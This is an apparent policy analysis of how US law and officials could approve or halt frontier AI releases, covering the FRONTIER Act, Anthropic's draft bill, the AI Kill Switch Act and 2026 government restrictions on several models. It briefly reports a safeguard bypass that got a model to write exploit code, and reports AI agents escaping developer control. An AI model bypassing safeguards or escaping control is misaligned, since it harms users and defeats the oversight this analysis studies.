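More money won't necessarily make reviews fast. A second-level audit takes months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than double for the best models during a six-month review. Rushed inquiries also have problems. Goyal and colleagues note that the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was done by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved.

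The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also points out that no statute authorises CAISI, so it relies on developers to let it test their models. Britain's experience suggests that a larger budget wouldn't fix this. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI. Yet Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give AISI their new models to test.

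## Deciding who decides, and limiting their power

Tests rarely settle whether a model is safe, so somebody has to decide what to do about the remaining doubt. That could be a government agency, a government-licensed private verifier, or a court acting on an agency's request.

### Agencies, verifiers and courts

| | Government agency | Licensed private verifier | Court, at an agency's request |
|---|---|---|---|
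| Expertise | Depends on its budget | Potentially the best, since it can pay market salaries | Little of its own; judges rely on each side's experts |
| Speed | Days for an emergency order, months for a full review | Fast if it already works inside the company | Hours for a temporary order, weeks or months for a full hearing |
| Access to secrets | Can see classified material and, if the law allows, demand the company's | Sees the company's secrets but usually not the government's | Can keep trade secrets under seal; classified evidence is awkward to use |
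| Independence from developers | Fairly high, though staff may come from the industry and return to it | Low if developers choose and pay it | High |
| Exposure to political pressure | High if the president can dismiss its head | Moderate, since it needs a government licence | Low, since federal judges serve for life |

A court can't run an approval system by itself. It acts only when someone brings a case, so every model would be released unless officials objected and won. That works for an emergency power, but where models need approval before release, a court is better suited to hearing appeals.

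Expertise also isn't enough to settle whether a model should be released, because the answer depends on how the decider weighs the benefits against the harms. An elected government has a better claim to make that judgement than a private firm, even if the firm understands the model better.

### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers assess the largest developers, let the Secretary of Commerce order a model stopped, and let the courts review that order. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 as H.R. 9925.

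Nobody would have to approve a model before its release. Larger developers must register and pay a fee, and each new model requires a report, but none of these steps requires an official to judge the model safe.

The bill has not become law. U.S. House records show that it went to two committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

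Developers in the bill's top tier must hire verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). To get a licence, an IVO submits a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan describes the IVO's tests and methods, how it will keep them current and prescribe corrections, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

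The IVO then has the right to see the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff, including those involved in internal use of its models. At least every six months, it reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad report. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable report, the IVO must send a supplement within seven days.

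The IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is essentially the comparison of *B* and *H* from the previous section, and the bill doesn't specify how to value either. The Under Secretary could fix some of the values by regulation. Otherwise two IVOs could disagree about the same model because one values a human life more highly.

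If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO can't itself stop the model.

Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable IVO gets its licence to hire one. The first six-monthly report could therefore arrive two years or more after the law passes, although the Secretary's emergency power is not subject to these delays.

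### Verifiers paid by the companies they assess

The developer chooses its IVO and would presumably pay it, although the bill doesn't say who pays. For the separate yearly audit of large developers, the bill bars any payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between auditor and company. It has no equivalent clause for IVOs, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing where IVOs get their money.

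Even if its fee is fixed, an IVO has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire a different one next year. Very few companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so losing one client could ruin it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to another agency.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, replies that IVOs will have reputations to protect and can lose their licences for biased or shoddy work. The threat to the licence is a good answer because it gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out.

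The argument from reputation is weaker. King observes that no developer wants an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers may also not want one known for being strict, so IVOs could compete on speed and price rather than rigour.

The bill's rules on lawsuits add to the problem. If a model that an IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since hardly any firm could insure against such claims. But the immunity covers only losses from an actual catastrophe, so a developer might still sue an IVO for raising a false alarm, unless their contract ruled it out.

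The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are really independent. A more direct remedy would be to collect fees from all developers in a common fund and have the Under Secretary assign the IVOs. Developers could then no longer shop around for an IVO, though they might get one that knows less about their systems.

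### An emergency order, day by day

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The model must risk contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of the listed ways, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or escape from the developer's control.

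The word "imminent" may add little to this definition. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm doesn't have to be close. A court might require more urgency.

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The table shows the longest the procedure can take.

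| Days after the developer receives the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Congress has a copy, with the preliminary reasons |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

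A developer that asks for a hearing immediately can shorten this, since a provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's ruling if no final order follows. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information for a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not."

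The developer gets to see all the information the Secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified material. That is fair to the developer but could discourage the Secretary from using intelligence reports. The Secretary also designates the hearing officer, so the same official issues the order and controls the hearing on it.

A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time, based on current facts. The order must state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

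Once an order is final, a developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days of the suit. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge may overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, not merely because the judge would have decided differently.

No court may review a provisional order until a final order replaces it. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, a company could lose 45 days of sales without a judge considering whether the order was justified. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether this covers a claim that a particular order punished a company for its opinions. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The Secretary doesn't have to publish the first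 one, however, so the public may hear of it only if the company or Congress discloses it.

The fine for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. The established laboratory in the earlier example, with $30 billion of revenue over 36 months, earns about $27 million a day, so paying the fine for a single violation might be cheaper than complying. The criminal penalties are a better deterrent, since anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison. The Secretary must also send Congress a report on the use of the power every six months.

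### The office that would run it

The Under Secretary would write the rules, license the IVOs and read their reports. The bill creates this office in one line of its definitions, with no budget and no special authority to hire technical staff. The fees the office collects from developers would cover only the cost of registration. An office with few experts of its own would depend heavily on what the IVOs chose to tell it.

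An earlier draft by the same sponsors gave CAISI much of this work and $100 million a year through 2029. King doesn't think CAISI needs to be the regulator. It could develop test methods that everyone respects, work King wants Congress to fund heavily, while other officials handle licences and enforcement. Separating the two jobs could keep CAISI's scientists out of political disputes, but it leaves the new office without money.

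The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote and would not have to follow the Under Secretary's advice on emergency orders. This makes the decision quick and makes it clear who is responsible. It also lets one member of the president's cabinet halt any frontier model.

### Anthropic's bill and the choice of a court

Anthropic proposed dividing power differently in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. These figures match the FRONTIER Act's, but the draft lists fewer causes: a biological weapon,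 a cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's controls.

The draft also relies on private evaluators, whom developers may pay as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so one that finds the danger halfway through could apparently wait until the end. An IVO, by contrast, has 72 hours from when it reaches its conclusion.

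These evaluators would register with Commerce but wouldn't need a licence. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Commerce could never set standards for them, so they would face the same commercial pressure as IVOs without the threat of losing a licence.

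Commerce would also have to make its own case to the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That omission may matter less than it seems, because the judge must find a catastrophic risk before blocking anything. The lack of deference is a bigger obstacle to blocking a model, because Commerce would have to convince a judge with no technical training, possibly within days, about a danger that experts may dispute.

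Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino compared that power with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, but accepted that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. Anthropic also said it would revise the draft, mainly its limits on state laws.

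Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should stop a model first and argue about it later. Mowshowitz points out that in workplace emergencies, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

That precedent suggests that going to court needn't be slow if the first order requires only modest evidence. A law could also combine the two approaches by having the Secretary's order take effect at once but lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. A mistaken order would then hold up the developer for ten days instead of up to 45, and officials could still act on the day they learned of the danger.

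### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

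The power applies in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). An agent that escapes from a test would qualify. It is less clear whether a model that follows a terrorist's instructions would, although the harm could be just as great.

The requirement to keep a working shutdown mechanism would be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act, because an emergency order achieves little if the developer can't carry it out. But Congress would have to reconcile the two bills. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure.

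### Free speech, delegated power and due process

A company that lost permission to release a model would probably sue. Mark and Scher examined the likely legal challenges in a 2025 paper and concluded that effective restrictions on developing and releasing dangerous models are possible if lawmakers draft them carefully.

The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of any rule that requires permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It held that a censor must quickly approve a film or go to court, that the censor carries the burden of proof, and that a judge must rule promptly. If these conditions applied to AI models, Anthropic's draft would come much closer to meeting them than the FRONTIER Act would. Under the Act, a company has to sue, and it may have to wait weeks before it can.

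The stricter safeguards for permits that depend on the content of speech may not apply to AI model releases. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The Supreme Court has asked for less when permits don't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that officials need adequate standards to guide them and that courts must be able to review their decisions.

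An approval law is therefore safest when it concerns what a model can do. Heron's condition on finding software vulnerabilities would be easier to defend than the limit on biased answers, because deciding which answers are biased can mean judging opinions. A biology test falls in between, since the danger comes from what the model tells people. China's questions about political content would almost certainly be unconstitutional as a condition of release in the United States.

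Congress can delegate decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion probably meets that test. A law that only required officials to keep unsafe models off the market would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The Supreme Court has also required Congress to clearly authorize agency powers of vast economic and political significance, so an approval system needs its own statute rather than a creative reading of an old one.

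Delegating power to private bodies also raises a legal problem. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates the sums needed, because the government agency makes the final decision. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs seem legally safe by that standard, since they can only recommend corrections and refer dangers to the Secretary. A law that let an IVO refuse a release by itself would be at much greater legal risk.

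Due process normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes something valuable from it, but officials may act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law allowing inspectors to halt a dangerous mine immediately. That law required a decision within five days if the operator asked for temporary relief. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days after a request for a hearing, which is probably its weakest point on due process.

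### Cato's objection and the case for a statute

A lawful procedure can still give officials too much leverage. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) shares Castro's worry that officials would use approval against companies they dislike, and also expects the agency to eventually serve the companies it regulates. The risk of retaliation is greater for AI than for most products because people use models to write and make images. An official who wanted a chatbot to be kinder to the president might only need to delay the company's application for a few months, without refusing it or stating the reason.

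This is a strong objection to an open-ended power of approval, but a weaker one to a narrow power, because an official who is allowed to consider only cyber and biological tests has fewer excuses for delay. Officials would still have to use some judgement, and a lot of it when assessing safety cases.

Londoño also thinks informal control is worse than a formal approval system. The White House's restrictions on models in 2026, which critics have called retaliatory, came without public criteria or a clear way to appeal. Under a statutory system, regulators would at least have to give reasons and stay within limits set by Congress. Londoño therefore wants Congress to create a system that applies only to significant risks, doesn't require approval of every model, and puts firm checks on regulators.

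The FRONTIER Act does part of this by discouraging officials from bypassing its procedure. If they restricted a model because of imminent catastrophic risk without following that procedure, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. Officials could try to avoid this by giving a different reason, such as espionage. Anthropic's draft wouldn't stop officials from using other powers to restrict a model. Cimino said it would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place.

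### A checklist for limiting the decider

Whoever gets the power to approve or stop models, the law should include:

- Published criteria, specific enough for a developer to test its own model against them. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any.
- Deadlines with a consequence. If a review runs over, the developer could go ahead unless the authority obtains a short extension from a judge. Automatic approval would reward a developer for stalling, and automatic refusal would reward the authority for it.
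- Written reasons, given to the developer with every decision and published with as few redactions as possible. They should identify the test or argument that failed and what would put it right.
- An appeal to someone the decider doesn't appoint, within days for an emergency order. A company should be able to challenge an order even after it has lapsed, or officials could avoid review by using only short ones.
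- Expiry of every restriction after a fixed period. The evidence needed to renew it should increase each time, because officials have had longer to investigate.
- Equal treatment of models with similar abilities, whoever made them. The authority should publish how long each application took and explain why it restricted one model but left a comparable one alone. The FRONTIER Act's reports to Congress would list the orders issued, but they wouldn't have to mention the models that officials chose not to restrict.

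## A test case: US government control of model releases in 2026

No American law requires a developer to get approval to release a frontier model. But in June 2026 federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to keep a third from the public for almost two weeks. They acted under few of the limits in the checklist above, so the episode gives some idea of how approval works without published rules.

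### From Mythos to the executive order

In April, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview for only a select group of companies (Neowin, *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*), a restriction Anthropic chose itself.

In May officials debated how much say the government should have in later launches. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The White House was also considering compulsory review, a plan Castro attacked that month. A draft executive order that Politico published on 22 May proposed a 90-day review window, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. PPC Land also quotes a consultant who says Trump put off signing the order after the industry objected. Officials also disagreed about how restrictive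 and how mandatory the programme should be, which caused weeks of delay, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It cut the 90 days to 30, which Politico called the industry's latest victory, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The text appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme that would work like this:

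1. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

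Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access, so a participating developer can't tell from it when the public launch may happen. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the scheme.

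Under one clause, this part of the order can't be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause doesn't restrict powers that officials already have under other laws. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't sue based on the first clause.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on existing funds. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

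### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. The US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic didn't need permission from any of them.

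Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they now need such checks.

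The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and later traced this to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

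Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic didn't say whether Commerce had made any of this a condition of lifting the controls.

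### Whether the bypass justified the directive

Anthropic complied but objected that the finding was narrow. It said the technique only got Fable to do routine defensive work that its safeguards were blocking out of caution. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, and three less capable ones (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the attack demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

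Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. One could reasonably defend the directive on the grounds that Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, and that officials knew on 12 June that one way past those safeguards worked. They may not have known how much else that method would unlock. The tests on other models show that this particular output added little to what attackers already had, but the tests are weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold against the next attempt.

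A suspension of a few days seems defensible, because pausing a hosted model while someone investigates is a modest precaution. Eighteen days is much harder to justify if Anthropic's tests were sound, because officials could have repeated them quickly. The government may have had other evidence, but it hasn't given the public a way to judge that.

Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This is persuasive if the standard was that any bypass is enough, since no developer knows how to build safeguards that nobody can get around. An authority therefore needs a way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

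- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. A regulator could use a scale like this, but it should decide for itself what score justifies a suspension, so that companies don't set the threshold for their own models.

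### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

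OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, with around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Accounts of who chose them differ in emphasis. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, and that OpenAI described the process as sending names and receiving feedback. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, Altman told staff that officials would approve customers case by case, but the criteria were unclear.

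These accounts are compatible, since OpenAI may have proposed every name and officials may have accepted nearly all of them. But if OpenAI waited for their answer before giving a customer access, officials could veto its customers. Under the executive order, developers and the government would choose partners together, although agencies hadn't yet written the framework for doing so.

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but criticized it publicly, arguing in its announcement that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI also reported that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, hadn't reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a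 complete working attack on its own.

On 8 July, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cited an Axios report that the White House had cleared a general release after technical tests and discussions with OpenAI executives. OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

### An unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that agencies had completed the order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta still hadn't seen the details when they went to a briefing on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share it only with a select group of companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected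 to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since publishing them would let developers train their models to pass and might reveal what American intelligence agencies know. But neither reason explains why the public can't see which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

Smaller developers were also unhappy, according to the subtitle of *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that some passages might have to stay confidential. Their main worries were public accountability and the risk that sharing the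 framework only with the largest companies would entrench those companies' models in the market. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own rules without having seen the administration's.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would be a serious problem for Britain's AISI, which depends on developers for early access.

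### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page accord sets out four layers of checks, including outside audits and independent board-level supervision. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

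The Accord is more about models that escape control, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had recently done, than about dangerous releases. The companies promised that their tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

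The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced deadlines that it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

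These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the following week. None of the five commitments lets officials decide whether a model is released, so the Accord is further from prior approval than what the government did in June.

### Whether this was approval in effect

Officially, the White House doesn't approve releases. The executive order disclaims any licensing power, and the source who explained the GPT-5.6 request to Axios denied that the administration was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary.

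Many observers with differing politics disagree. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who co-wrote the case for regulating large developers, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "backdoor" licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the day the preview began, argues that the order created involuntary preapproval while claiming to create a voluntary testing programme.

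Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of questions, makes the fullest version of the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He grants that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let officials set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when everyone else does. In his account, the directive against Anthropic then served as an implicit threat to other developers, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later wasn't entirely free.

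The claim about the threat is plausible but hard to prove. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of a similar directive can't explain all of its cooperation. But Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, and he called the limited one "bad news". Since OpenAI badly wanted to launch and had no legal duty to wait, it probably expected trouble if it didn't wait.

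Under prior approval, a developer can't go ahead if the authority does nothing. By that measure, the three best-documented cases differ:

- Anthropic launched Fable 5 without permission, so the directive worked like a recall. Once the model was offline, however, it would have stayed there if officials had done nothing. Its return needed approval in the full sense.
- OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. In practice it kept the model in preview until officials cleared it, which was approval in everything but law.
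- Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, Forlini reports, with no mention of a wait for clearance. That looks more like notification.

So officials did approve releases in the summer of 2026, despite the order's disclaimer. Calling this a licensing system would imply that developers of frontier models generally need permission. The evidence for that comes from two developers over about four weeks, and the framework that might settle the question is secret. Sexton's description of it as a standing veto fits better, because officials can stop a hosted American model when they are worried about it but don't have to examine every one.

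### Measuring the decisions against a fair procedure

The table applies seven tests to the government's two main interventions.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control powers | A request, which OpenAI accepted |
| Criteria | None published | None published |
| Evidence | An outside report that Anthropic thought showed little | Government tests, with no published results |
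| Equal treatment | Other models that could do the same things stayed available | A request before launch, where Anthropic had received an order after it |
| Deadline | None announced; the controls lasted 18 days | None announced; the preview lasted 13 days |
| Reasons | No specifics in the letter | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Appeal | Limited, and too slow to matter | No formal decision to appeal against |

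Export controls were an awkward legal basis for the directive, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners, whereas a safety regulator asks whether a product is too dangerous for anyone. On paper, the directive barred a Canadian nurse in Ohio from using Fable 5 but allowed an American criminal to go on using it. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. The Commerce Department had also generally advised cloud companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely isn't an export of it. Anthropic might have used this advice to challenge the directive in court, but it complied and negotiated instead.

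A legal challenge would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for the Commerce Department's controls, exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims, which a court would hardly have begun to hear in 18 days.

OpenAI suffered less, but it had agreed to a request, so there was no decision for a judge to overturn. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic reached the federal courts because the department had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Officials who want to avoid the courts therefore have a reason to make requests instead of giving orders.

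The most serious charge, and the hardest to assess, is that the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI unequally. Anthropic was already fighting the administration over the Department of War's designation when it lost both models without warning. OpenAI kept its preview customers, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's account, it could do what Fable had done. The difference looks like punishment, but it could also reflect timing. Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people when officials heard about the bypass, whereas they could discuss GPT-5.6 before anyone had it. The two restrictions also lasted for similar periods. Conner, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether officials had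 treated the two companies alike, and would have helped officials defend themselves if they had.

The choice of trusted partners leaves more room for favouritism, because officials can help or harm a customer without affecting the developer. Conner imagines an administration that secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the criteria and the list of partners are secret.

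### Lessons for a statute

Castro and Londoño fear that the power to approve model releases would let officials punish companies they dislike. The events of June make this fear more credible but weaken it as an argument against a statute, because officials turned out to have much of that power already, and they will keep it if Congress does nothing. A new law would help only if it also restricted their existing powers, as the FRONTIER Act partly tries to do. Otherwise officials could go back to export controls whenever the new procedure was inconvenient.

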